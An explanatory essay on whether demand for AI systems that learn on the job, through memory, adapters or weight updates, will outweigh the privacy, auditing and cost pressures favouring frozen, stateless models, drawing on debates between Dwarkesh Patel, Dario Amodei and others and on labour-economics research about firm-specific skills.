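# Whether demand for on-the-job learning will defeat the pressures toward stateless AI models

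## What a stateless model is, and the ways a deployed system can learn

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it has produced an answer or an instruction to another program. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them, first using a very large body of text and then using examples and human ratings that steer the model towards useful and acceptable answers. A saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint, which the developer can test, release or return to later.

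Developers of most commercial models then stop adjusting them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, conversations don't change the weights, so customers use the same model that evaluators tested until the developer ships another version. Developers may well train that next version on customer feedback, but training and use happen at different times.

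*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, a 2026 paper on regulating AI systems, attributes the freezing of a model's weights to catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. That is probably only part of the reason. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, adds that hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist if every piece of user feedback changed its weights. A fixed model is also cheaper to run because one copy of the weights can answer many customers at once.

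A model with frozen weights still adapts to the text in its context window, which holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the product has added, up to a fixed length. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, the limit was roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels. A session is everything that happens within one context window. If a user corrects the model early in a session, the correction stays in the window and affects later answers. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts only until the session ends, when the window is emptied.

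In a stateless deployment, nothing from one session changes how the model behaves in the next. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, instead uses "stateless" to mean only that the weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so a chatbot that stores a user's name and brings it up a month later is still stateless. The two ideas need separate names, because a product with frozen weights can still carry a great deal from one session to the next. Lin finds that some people wrongly believe a chatbot learns from everything they type, while others wrongly believe it keeps nothing, and suggests asking where a given product stores information and how it reuses it.

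### The parts of a system that can change

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, give a compact way to put this. They treat a system's output as a random draw from a distribution p( · | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, meaning everything it carries in from its past. It helps to split z into three parts:

y ~ p( · | x, θ, c, M)

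Here y is the output, θ the weights, c the earlier contents of the session, and M any store outside the model, such as a file of notes or a database. After each turn, an update rule changes the state in response to the input, the output and any feedback. In a fully frozen system the rule leaves the state unchanged, so the same input gives the same distribution of outputs for every user on every day, though individual answers still vary because each is a random draw.

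Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of learning according to which part moves.

**In-context learning** changes c. The system accumulates information during a session and loses it when the session ends. This is the only kind of learning that stateless deployment permits.

**Storage-based learning** changes M. The system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions. Chatbot memory features work this way, as do the "skill" files kept by some agents (models that software allows to take actions, such as editing files or sending messages). *Memento-Skills*, a 2026 paper on such agents, uses the same notation and describes how an agent's behaviour changes as its skill memory M grows while θ stays fixed. Stored text has no effect until the system copies it into the context window, so external memory relies on in-context learning and has the same limits.

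In **parameter-based learning**, the system changes its own weights, θ, in response to what happens after release, and the change lasts across sessions. Adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained for one purpose and added to an unchanged base model, also count. *Transformer* compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook.

The boundaries between these levels are blurry. A session that ran for months would serve much the same purpose as a lasting memory, so *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, the first of a series of posts on AI safety, counts very long contexts as a weak form of continual learning. New versions are harder to classify. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude ordinary version releases and one-off retraining because neither involves continuous and autonomous adaptation. A broader definition, which counts any lasting change in behaviour that comes from experience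 after release, would include a new version that the developer had trained on customers' corrections. Such a version would be a gated update, since the developer would normally test it before release. Excluding new versions seems reasonable if they come out twice a year, but if they came out every day, it would be hard to say why they should not count as continual learning.

### Who gets the benefit of a lesson

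The levels don't specify whether a system changes for one user or for all users. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that both storage-based and parameter-based learning can run either separately for each user or centrally in a single model. We call the first siloed learning and the second pooled learning.

*Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of machines that act in the physical world, describes a method for pooling robots' experience called Learning While Deploying. Each round of experience from a fleet of robots updates one general model, which the developer then sends back to the whole fleet. Every robot gets what the others learned, along with any damage to earlier skills, so the developer has to test for lost abilities after every round. Keeping new skills in separate modules avoids most of this damage, but something must then choose the right module for each task, and the frozen parts cannot improve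 through further training.

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, a 2026 paper on coding assistants, describes an example of siloed learning in the weights. A language model extracts a list of facts from a user's recent conversations and turns each fact into a varied set of short practice conversations of the kind the user is likely to have. An adapter is then trained on these conversations. The paper also reports that commercial assistants overwhelmingly rely instead on memory that works through the context window.

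A silo can cover more than one person. If the customer is a company, what the system learns from one employee can reach her colleagues without reaching a competitor.

### A correction on Monday, the same case on Tuesday

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to sort its invoices into accounts. On Monday the agent books a supplier's bill under repairs. The accountant tells it that the supplier leases coffee machines to the firm, so the bill belongs under equipment leases. On Tuesday another bill arrives from the same supplier. Corrections like the accountant's are common in real use. *Learning on the Job*, a 2026 paper on agents with frozen weights, lists similar signals, such as whether a customer accepted a solution or a worker had to edit a draft before sending it.

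Under stateless deployment, the agent books every later bill correctly on Monday as long as the session stays open, but on Tuesday it is as likely to choose repairs as it was before the correction, and the accountant has to explain again. With siloed memory, the agent writes a note on Monday ("this supplier: equipment leases"), finds it on Tuesday and books the bill correctly. With a siloed adapter, an overnight training run might turn the correction into several dozen practice exchanges about coffee machines and leases, and Tuesday's agent would give the right answer without looking up a note.

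The accountant's correction is awkward to pool across customers, because another firm may use the same supplier for actual repairs, and the lesson will then produce errors there. A change in the tax rules is a better candidate for pooling, since it applies to everyone. *RADE*, a 2026 framework for deploying language models safely, argues that the needs grouped under "continual learning" arise on different timescales, and that developers should not meet all of them by changing weights. Under this approach, the accountant's correction would go into memory at once. Only a pattern that proved stable might later justify changing the weights, with tests to check whether the model had lost any abilities.

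| Form of learning | What remains on Tuesday | For whom | Who can inspect it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the session | Nothing | The accountant, on Monday only | The accountant, by reading the conversation | Close the session |
| Siloed memory | A written note | The firm | The firm, if the product shows its notes, and the provider | Delete or edit the note |
| Pooled memory | A note in a common store | Every customer whose agent retrieves it | The provider | The provider deletes the note |
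| Siloed weights | Changed parameters in the firm's adapter | The firm | Nobody can read the rule directly; the provider can test for it | Discard the adapter or restore an earlier one |
| Pooled weights | Changed parameters in the common model | Every customer | Nobody can read the rule directly; the provider can test for it | Restore an earlier checkpoint, at the cost of everyone's later lessons |

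Memory and weights differ most in the last column. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a harmful document can be deleted from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Discarding a whole adapter does work, but it also discards everything else the adapter learned.

Written notes are not automatically transparent. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the same series as *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, distinguishes the format of a memory from the way the system finds and uses it. An agent might keep its notes in plain English but retrieve them through a numerical search that is hard to interpret, or act on a note without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The post favours designs in which the agent writes each memory through an explicit step and people can edit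 or roll back any of them. Deleting a note may not delete the conversation it came from, because the provider may keep logs and use them to train a later model. Written notes are the easiest form of learning to audit, but they also keep personal details in readable form. Lin places many of the privacy risks in this external layer of logs, profiles and documents.

### What "defeat" could mean

The case for learning starts with users' frustration at having to repeat corrections. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a coding assistant that makes the same mistake on a team's code after a hundred corrections, and concludes that the pressure towards continual learning is "immense". On this view, buyers will pay for agents that improve with use and drop those that don't.

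Privacy, auditing, safety and the cost of serving customers who no longer share one model all favor stateless models. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warns that safety tests may stop being valid for a model that keeps learning after it is tested, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to follow how such systems change over time. Some people also doubt that meeting the demand for on-the-job learning requires anything new. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling up current systems will produce results indistinguishable from human learning.

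Whether learning "defeats" these pressures depends on what would count as a win, and there are at least three candidates.

The weakest way for a deployed system to learn is through memory added to a frozen model. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory features as widely used and changes to the weights after release as a matter of research. If memory is enough to meet the demand for on-the-job learning, stateless deployment has already declined considerably, while the use of frozen weights has declined very little. Developers still have one set of weights to test and one shared copy to serve. The tests cover less than they seem to, because a growing memory store can change what the system does, but an auditor can at least read the store.

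Giving each customer a private learner would be a larger change. Each firm would have its own adapter or its own copy of the model, and what the model learned would stay inside the firm, so auditing would suffer more than privacy. A provider with a thousand such customers would have a thousand models changing in different ways, and tests of the released checkpoint would not exactly describe any of them. The provider would also have to store, load and maintain them all.

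The strongest outcome is one model that learns from everyone. It is the hardest to reconcile with privacy, because what one customer teaches it can appear in another customer's answers. A bad lesson also reaches every customer. It compares better with the private learners on cost and auditing than one might expect, because there is only one model to serve and test. If the provider releases changes only as gated updates, each version stays fixed long enough for someone to examine it.

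Which of these methods buyers will push for depends largely on how much of a job can be written down in notes. A note can easily record the supplier and its coffee machines. It may not capture the lesson behind the correction if the accountant is relying on a feel for which bills look odd at this particular firm. *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of tests for AI systems, aims at this kind of knowledge. Its tasks share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, that only a system with state can discover.

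People disagree about whether text can hold enough of what a deployed model needs to learn. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* finds a strong case that some learning requires changing the weights, because language models handle many interrelated details in the context window poorly. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* reports Steven Byrnes's stronger argument that open-ended learning is impossible without such changes. It also reports a Twitter poll in which most respondents expected the first AI that could stand in for an office worker to rely on text files and retrieval. The poll is weak evidence, but Byrnes and the respondents could both be right if office work does not require open-ended learning.

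## The argument that automating jobs requires learning on the job

The best-known case for on-the-job learning comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast. His June 2025 essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* explains why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all knowledge work, later than some of his guests do. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for the podcast to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and help draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten on these tasks and complained that they stayed at that level. His human video editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what viewers responded to and what excited him. Models did pick up some of his taste within a session. After he had rewritten the first few paragraphs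 of an essay, their suggestions for the next paragraph got better. But they lost what they had learned when the session ended, so he still hires people.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* extends the argument from his own podcast to the whole economy. Patel doesn't set it out in steps, but the two essays together come to something like this:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
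2. Nobody can teach a current model in this way, because it loses each session's corrections when the session ends.
3. Better instructions don't fill the gap, and neither does training a model in advance for each task.
4. A model that did learn on the job would be worth far more than today's models, partly because its copies could combine what they learned.
5. Developers want to release advances quickly, so one of them will ship such a learner, buyers will reward it and rivals will copy it.

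The last step of the argument has the least support. Patel writes about the incentive to release early, the speed of copying and the jump in value, but neither essay weighs that jump against privacy, audit or the cost of serving customers. The conclusion that stateless deployment is doomed therefore goes beyond what the essays argue.

People also tend to treat a reply to one part of this argument as a reply to all of it. The weakest claim is that jobs require some kind of lasting learning, which a file of notes might provide. A stronger claim is that they require learning in the weights, and the strongest is that they require one shared learner. Patel defends the need for learning in both essays, and in 2026 he argued outright that the learning must reach the weights. He says only that a shared learner would be enormously valuable, which doesn't imply that any job requires one.

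### Coding agents and the codebase

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that most of the economic value of AI can arrive without learning on the job. In *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, from February 2026, Patel asked him when a model would be able to acquire what one of Patel's video editors knows after six months. Amodei answered that a capable enough model with control of a computer would look through the earlier interviews, read what people had posted about them, study the history of edits, and question Patel and his staff. He thought unreliable computer use was one of the main obstacles. Patel objected that he had the same trouble with text-only tasks. The models might manage seven out of ten at picking clips from a transcript, but he couldn't work with them over time to help them improve.

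The rise from five to seven reflects one man's impressions of slightly different tasks, but frozen models do get better at his work with each new release. A new release still lacks information about what this particular podcast needs.

Amodei's best evidence was coding. He said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, and that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code themselves. Patel replied that coding is unusual because the codebase already serves as a memory outside the agent, and he didn't know how many other jobs had something similar. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because if an agent can learn from the codebase in one session what takes a new engineer six months, it can get from its context window what Patel wanted it to learn on the job.

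Both men seem right about coding. A frozen model doesn't need to retain its own experience when a team has written down nearly everything a newcomer needs. But that is weak evidence about work whose lessons nobody has recorded. Video editing is probably in between, since a history of edits shows what the editor cut but seldom why.

They also disagreed about how much the coding agents help. Patel cited an experiment from the year before, in which experienced developers believed AI tools had sped them up while their merged output fell by about 20%. Amodei answered that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and estimated that coding models sped up work by 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Anthropic sells the product, and the experiment predates most of the tools now in use, so neither Amodei's estimate nor the experiment is much of a guide to how much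 an agent with frozen weights can do.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered the June essay differently, in comments the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Greenblatt agrees that learning on the job is very useful and, like Patel, doubts that AI could automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he thinks some other weakness stops the AI first on most useful tasks. He says software engineering agents couldn't then match what a person does in three hours, typically because they were confused or bad at working through a task on their own. He allows that an inability to learn might be the limit on Patel's podcasting tasks.

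Greenblatt's reply is about which obstacle comes first, and it weakens as agents improve. By early 2026 Amodei could point to engineers who had handed all their coding over to AI. As agents get less confused, buyers may well notice their failure to remember last week's work more than any other flaw. The reply therefore counts more against the urgency of demand for on-the-job learning in 2025 than against the claim that jobs require it.

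Patel also cites slow adoption as evidence. He argues that large companies haven't rebuilt their work around language models because the models lack certain abilities, and he calls the usual explanation, that new technology spreads slowly, an excuse. Companies routinely hire strangers, he reasons, and an AI worker that can read every internal message in minutes should be easier to take on. Amodei replied that a big company has to get a product past its lawyers, its security staff and several layers of management. He said individual developers and start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before large enterprises do, although the product is the same for all of them. If that is right, missing abilities can't be the whole explanation, and slow adoption is weak support for the first two steps of Patel's argument.

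Mowshowitz adds that the comparison with employees leaves out how much employers invest in them. Many new employees take years to become worth what they cost and take up senior colleagues' time, while hardly anyone has put comparable effort into teaching an AI system a single job. That has made sense so far because better models keep arriving, but he expects the effort to become worthwhile soon whether or not progress stalls.

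### Training a model for the job beforehand

If developers could train a model in advance on everything the work involves, it would have little left to learn on the job. Developers are spending heavily on something like this. They buy practice environments that imitate web browsers, spreadsheets and other office software, and use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Patel thinks this spending implies that developers expect models to keep learning badly on the job, because models that were about to learn as people do wouldn't need to practice Excel first.

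Amodei rejects this inference. He told Patel that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill, just as a language model's initial training doesn't cover every possible sentence. He compared this approach to the step from GPT-1, an early OpenAI model that learned from a narrow range of fiction and generalised poorly, to GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of internet text. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, though not very well, without having seen that exact problem. Training on varied office tasks might similarly produce a model that can pick up an unfamiliar job within a session. In-context learning alone would then meet the need for learning on the job.

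One reader, commenting on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site, proposed testing whether models that have trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster after release, with no further training. Patel now says that how far such training generalises is an open empirical question.

Patel's best example of what prior training misses comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel argued that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a person needs only some feedback in words. He thinks every job contains a great many such tasks, which differ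 from day to day.

Greenblatt was replying to the June essay, which doesn't contain this story, but part of his reply is relevant to it. He thinks people learn at work largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. AI systems judge their own work less reliably and need many more examples, but he regards both as differences of degree that are shrinking. For Patel's own tasks, he thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, in a loop that an AI could run. Nobody had yet made that into an easy product. Patel had considered the idea in June 2025 and said it sounded really hard. A year later, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he proposed a version of it that he calls dreaming, in which the model would use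 large amounts of computing power to build practice environments for one user's work and train in them. He still describes it as speculative.

The same essay raises an objection to training in advance that is harder to answer. Reinforcement learning works best when a developer can run thousands of attempts from the same starting point, as with a copy of a software project. Nobody can do that with a court case, an election campaign or a new business. Each happens once, its result may take months or years to appear, and much of what there is to learn emerges only during the work. Training in advance therefore looks like a poor substitute for practice in such jobs.

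In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Yet he accepts that this inefficiency can be worthwhile, since a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Developers can also train for common tasks in bulk. He adds that how much of a job can't be trained for in advance is a question about jobs rather than about AI research. These concessions narrow the claim that jobs require learning to the uncommon parts of each job.

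### Whether the lesson has to reach the weights

Even if this uncommon part is large, the weights may not need to change, because the system could keep its lessons in external memory. Patel argues against this with an analogy. A student tries the saxophone once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes careful notes on what went wrong, and another beginner reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. However many times this is repeated, no set of notes will let a beginner play well at the first attempt.

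Mowshowitz isn't convinced. He replies that a language model can read millions of tokens of notes, build software tools for itself and hand parts of the task to other copies, and that its owner can restart it from exactly the same state as often as he likes. With enough work, Mowshowitz says, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone. He thinks Patel's trouble with essays is easier still to solve. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach the model Patel's style within a session, Patel can collect good examples and put them in at the start of every session.

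That reply seems strong on style, because it rests on Patel's own report that in-session correction works. It is weaker for the other failures he describes. Claude Code summarises a long session when the context window fills up, and Patel found that it would then undo code improvements he and the agent had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for them. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason into the code as a comment. This works only if somebody recognises at the time which lesson will matter later. Someone who can play the saxophone, or who has an editor's sense of pace, may not be able to write that skill down at all.

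Nathan Lambert, who expects scaling to be enough, goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (August 2025) and objects to the goal of making AI resemble a human employee. He compares AI to aviation, writing that the industry is no longer trying to build a bird and is instead trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the 737 as fast as it can. He thinks language-model systems will certainly learn continually, but not the way people do. He points to ChatGPT's memory feature, which had become much better for him.

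Lambert agrees that systems need to learn but denies that this has to involve updating their weights. Replying to readers in the comments on his newsletter, Interconnects, he argued that with more context, computing power and tools, models will behave as though they had learned. He admitted that Patel's kind of learner would make a better AI, but doubted that it mattered now if it was twenty years away. One reader compared existing memory features to a person with amnesia relying on a very long diary, and wondered whether a personal adapter could store what those features miss. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that takes Lambert's side, argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, though the training method it suggests for achieving this is an untested sketch.

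Amodei's position on this point is close to Lambert's. He described learning in context as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than human learning on the job, but real, and noted that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He told Patel that longer contexts are an engineering problem of training on long contexts and then finding the hardware to serve them. Patel asked about reports that models get worse as their contexts fill up. Amodei thought this could happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones.

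Context limits are a bigger problem for the video editor. Patel estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so the raw footage of a single three-hour interview would overflow the context Amodei had in mind, before the model had looked at any earlier episode. Transcripts are far smaller, but they leave out most of what an editor works on.

Patel's 2026 essay also works out what a long context costs in memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token, known as the KV cache, so that it needn't recompute them. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes per token this way, which comes to some 320 gigabytes for a million tokens. In training, the same model compressed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each:

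(70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits) ÷ (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The context therefore takes up about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights do. Patel concludes that a system can't keep adding to its context for years and must instead compress experience as people do, keeping the intuition and discarding the transcript. As he acknowledges, Llama 3 is an old model and developers have since found ways to shrink the cache, but the gap is so wide that his conclusion probably still holds for ever-growing context. The argument applies much less to a written memory that the agent searches as needed, because that takes up very little storage.

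Each weight update in training teaches a model very little, so storing a lesson in the weights takes far more examples than learning it in context. Patel observes that the products that have managed to learn after release have had to learn one thing from millions of users. A person could learn from a single user's sessions, but current training methods need more data. Patel puts some hope in on-policy self-distillation. At the end of a long session, the developer trains the base model to make the predictions that the same model made with the whole session in its context. If this works, the base model retains what it learned in the session without retaining the rest of the session's content.

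This method trains the model on its own predictions from late in the session, so the model must first learn the right thing in context, as Patel says. The proposal therefore relies on the same ability that Amodei and Lambert rely on, and uses the weights to store what the model has learned, at lower cost and perhaps in a more general form. That is a real advantage, but the saxophone analogy suggests a stronger claim, that notes can never teach the skill. The method also fails for any skill that the model can't learn within a session.

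### One learner for every customer

Patel argues that copies of a model, unlike people, could merge their experience, so that one AI would in effect learn every job in the economy at once. In December he described an idea from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents do different jobs and bring what they learned back to a central model, which absorbs it in batches. Patel thinks pooling experience might make AI improve very rapidly even if researchers discovered nothing new.

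Greenblatt finds this reasonable, but he notes that the rise might be slower if learning from few examples needs a lot of computing power. Patel expects diminishing returns, where the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing that the others had missed. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site replied that some jobs have a much longer tail of rare situations than consulting, and that even the billionth copy of an AI researcher would run into something new.

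The steps of the argument are also in tension. Patel thinks jobs need learning because so much of what workers know is particular to one company, and he writes in 2026 that a developer can't put such knowledge into a shared training run. The invoice agent's lesson about coffee machines was of that kind, and it was useless or worse to other customers. The more of a job's value lies in such lessons, the stronger the case for learning and the weaker the case for pooling. Millidge's picture eases the tension, because the agents keep their specialised knowledge and send only the general part back to the centre, but the value of a shared learner then depends on how much general knowledge there is to send.

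Patel's view of competition between AI developers has shifted. In December 2025 he expected no runaway winner, because once one developer got a crude form of continual learning to work, others could use it, see roughly how it had been done, and soon build their own. He noted that earlier supposed advantages of scale, such as having more users to learn from, had done little to separate the leading companies. By August 2026, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* argued that a lead would become increasingly valuable, because the best model would get the hardest work and learn most from it. Customers would also find it hard to leave, since changing supplier would be like dismissing a worker with months of experience and training a new one. These positions aren't strictly contradictory, as rivals can copy a method without getting the experience a competitor has gathered with it, but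 they differ on how strongly the market would reward the first developer to build a model that learns continually.

Patel expects companies to foresee the lock-in and try to avoid it. He thinks developers will respond by offering discounts to customers who let the model train on their sessions, and perhaps by withholding their best models from those who refuse. This is the closest he comes to weighing demand for on-the-job learning against privacy, but he is guessing about bargaining power, and there is no evidence yet on either side.

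Patel also roughly estimates the cost of private weights. A provider uses its chips efficiently only when it runs many requests through the same weights at once, more than 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese open model. A big company whose staff and agents produce that much traffic could have its own changing copy at reasonable cost, but one person with a private copy might pay over a hundred times as much for the same computation. This extra cost applies to full copies of the weights, and Patel leaves open that adapters on a common base model could avoid it. If they can't, private learners will be least affordable for the customers who would gain the most from them, such as a small laboratory with its own way of preparing slides or a podcast with one demanding host.

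## What labour economics shows about learning at work

Whether a small laboratory would gain much from its own private learner depends on how much of its staff's knowledge would be useless elsewhere. Economists call this knowledge firm-specific human capital, skill gained at work that is worth more to the current employer than to any other. Patel's case for on-the-job learning depends largely on how much of it jobs require.

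### Who pays for training

Gary Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, set out the standard theory. General training raises a worker's output at many firms. For example, a machinist trained in the army can find work in the steel industry. Specific training raises a worker's output more at the firm that provides the training than at other firms. Learning how an organisation works is specific training. Becker also counts the money a firm spends on finding and testing a new employee, because the firm loses that money if the employee leaves.

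For a worker who trains only in the first period, he writes:

MP₀ + G = W₀ + C

MP₀ is what the worker could have produced in that period without stopping to train, W₀ is the wage, and C is the full cost of training, including lost output. G is the firm's later return, the present value of everything the worker produces above his wage in the following periods.

If the training is general and employers compete for workers, other firms will bid the trained worker's wage up to the value of his new output. His employer then earns no return on the training, so the worker pays its full cost by accepting a lower wage at first. The American armed forces were an exception. They paid for training without matching civilian wages afterwards, and people with skills that civilian employers wanted were the least likely to re-enlist. Becker reports that well over 90% of American airline pilots had received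 much of their training in the forces.

Specific training doesn't raise the wage a worker could get elsewhere, so the firm could pay the whole cost and keep the whole return. But the firm would lose its investment if the worker quit, and a worker who had paid for the training would lose that money if the firm laid him off. Becker concludes that they share both cost and return. If a is the firm's share, C is the cost of training and MP₀ is the worker's marginal product in the first period, the first-period wage is W₀ = MP₀ − (1 − a)C. He cites the economist Alfred Marshall's example of a head clerk whose departure might cost the business several times his salary, although he probably couldn't earn half that salary anywhere else.

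Employers don't follow this theory closely. Using an American survey of young people, Loewenstein and Spletzer found that employers almost always pay the direct costs of on-site training and often pay for courses that look general, such as those at business schools. General training also raised wages more when an earlier employer had paid for it than when the current one had, which suggests that the current employer keeps part of the return. One explanation, from *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002), is that an employer that can provide specific training also gains from providing general training. Buyers of AI might similarly pay to teach an agent some things that would be useful to other firms.

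### How much pay rises with tenure

If workers share the return on specific training, their pay should rise with tenure, the time they have spent with one employer, by more than general experience would explain. Economists have disagreed for almost forty years about whether it does. Altonji and Shakotko estimated in 1987 that ten years of tenure raised wages by about 7%, while Topel put the gain at roughly 25% in 1991. In *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?* (2005), Altonji and Williams reanalysed the data behind both estimates and found a gain of about 12%, which they thought was probably still too high because of the wage measure that all three studies used.

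The main difficulty is that people who suit their jobs tend to earn more and stay longer, so long tenure would go with high pay even if nobody learned anything. Altonji and Shakotko removed fixed differences between good and bad matches by using how far a worker's tenure in a given year was above or below its average over the same job. Another difficulty is that each year in a job adds a year to both tenure and experience, so researchers can separate their effects only by using people who change jobs, who may not be typical.

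Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026), in *Returns to Tenure*, compared 47 published studies and found that estimates of the wage return to up to ten years of tenure range from close to zero to nearly 30%. Some newer work suggests that the low estimates are too low. A firm that is doing well raises pay and hires, so its average tenure falls as its wages rise. Allowing for this raised the estimates by 20 to 40% in German and Portuguese data. Theodoropoulos and Singleton conclude that nobody should read these figures directly as returns to firm-specific skill.

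Part of the apparent wage gain from staying with an employer may come from staying in a line of work. A nurse who moves to another hospital keeps most of what she knows about nursing. *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* uses the same household survey as Topel and finds that the gain from tenure almost vanishes after accounting for total experience in the industry, although the result varies by occupation. Theodoropoulos and Singleton report that estimates of the gain also tend to fall when researchers count years in the occupation. In *Labor Mobility and Wages*, Mincer and Jovanovic estimated that only about a quarter of lifetime wage growth comes from firm-specific experience, with about half from general experience and a quarter from moving between firms.

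These results seem to favour frozen models that developers update from time to time. If an accountant's skill is mostly knowledge of accounting, a developer can train one model on it and sell the model to everyone. But pay is a poor measure of firm-specific skill, because Becker's theory implies that the employer keeps part of the return, and that part can't be measured from wages alone. A head clerk's pay could rise very little with tenure even if the firm would be in serious trouble without them.

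### What a firm loses when a worker dies

In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied how losing a worker affects a firm by looking at firms where a worker had died unexpectedly. Resignations are hard to learn from because a worker may leave when the firm is already in trouble, whereas a sudden death has much less to do with how the business is going.

Jäger and Heining used German social security records to find about 34,000 deaths between 1980 and 2007 at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. The workers were under 65, had full-time jobs, and had not been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. The researchers matched each of them with a worker at another firm who hadn't died, based on age, sex, education, earnings, firm size and average pay at the firm. They compared the two firms over the following years. Before the deaths, pay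 at the two groups of firms had followed the same path.

After a worker died, the remaining staff's earnings rose by about €187 each in the first year, or 0.66%, and they became slightly more likely to stay. If a newcomer could fully replace the dead worker, the firm would hire one and its other workers' pay would not change. Over five years, the extra earnings of all the colleagues came to about €4,241 per firm, around 13% of what the dead worker had earned in a year. Firms hired 0.40 additional workers on average in the first year, but employment was 0.34 workers lower than at the comparison firms. By the third year, the gap was too small to detect.

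Pay rose more for colleagues in the same broad occupation as the worker who died. When a manager died, the pay of people in other occupations fell, perhaps because their work had depended on the manager's, though the estimates for managers are imprecise. The pay effect lasted only when the worker who died had been at the firm for more than ten years, as one would expect if long-serving staff know things that newcomers don't.

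Jäger and colleagues fitted a model to estimate the cost of replacing a worker. In the model, firms raise pay to keep their existing staff because new staff are expensive to find and train. The estimated cost was between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. The lower figure allows for the possibility that some of the existing staff's extra earnings were for longer hours. Surveys that ask firms about hiring and training usually give a cost of about one month's pay.

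This estimate is better evidence that replacing people is expensive than the wage studies are, but it doesn't show how much of the expense comes from lost knowledge. It also includes the cost of finding and hiring candidates, retaining the departed worker's colleagues, and losing someone who happened to suit the job. The study had no suitable data on revenue or output. A firm that takes on another AI agent doesn't have to search for candidates, so the cost of replacing a person is roughly an upper limit on the value of what a learning agent could retain.

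### A support tool that passed on experience

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an AI tool that gave newcomers some of what experienced colleagues knew. Their data cover 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The tool ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, which the tool's vendor had fine-tuned on the company's past conversations, with labels for whether the problem was solved, how long it took, and whether the worker was a top performer. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and links to the company's documentation, which the worker could use or ignore.

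The company gave workers the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare changes in each worker's output with changes among colleagues who didn't yet have it. Access wasn't random for most workers, but the 22 people who received the tool in a small, earlier randomised pilot showed gains of similar size.

On average, the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth of workers gained 36%, while the most skilled gained nothing and the quality of their work fell slightly. New workers started at about 1.8 problems an hour and, without the tool, reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months. New workers with the tool reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months.

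A worker who copies good suggestions looks just like one who has learned, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling the improvement a learning curve. But software outages showed that at least some workers had learned. When the tool stopped working, people who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

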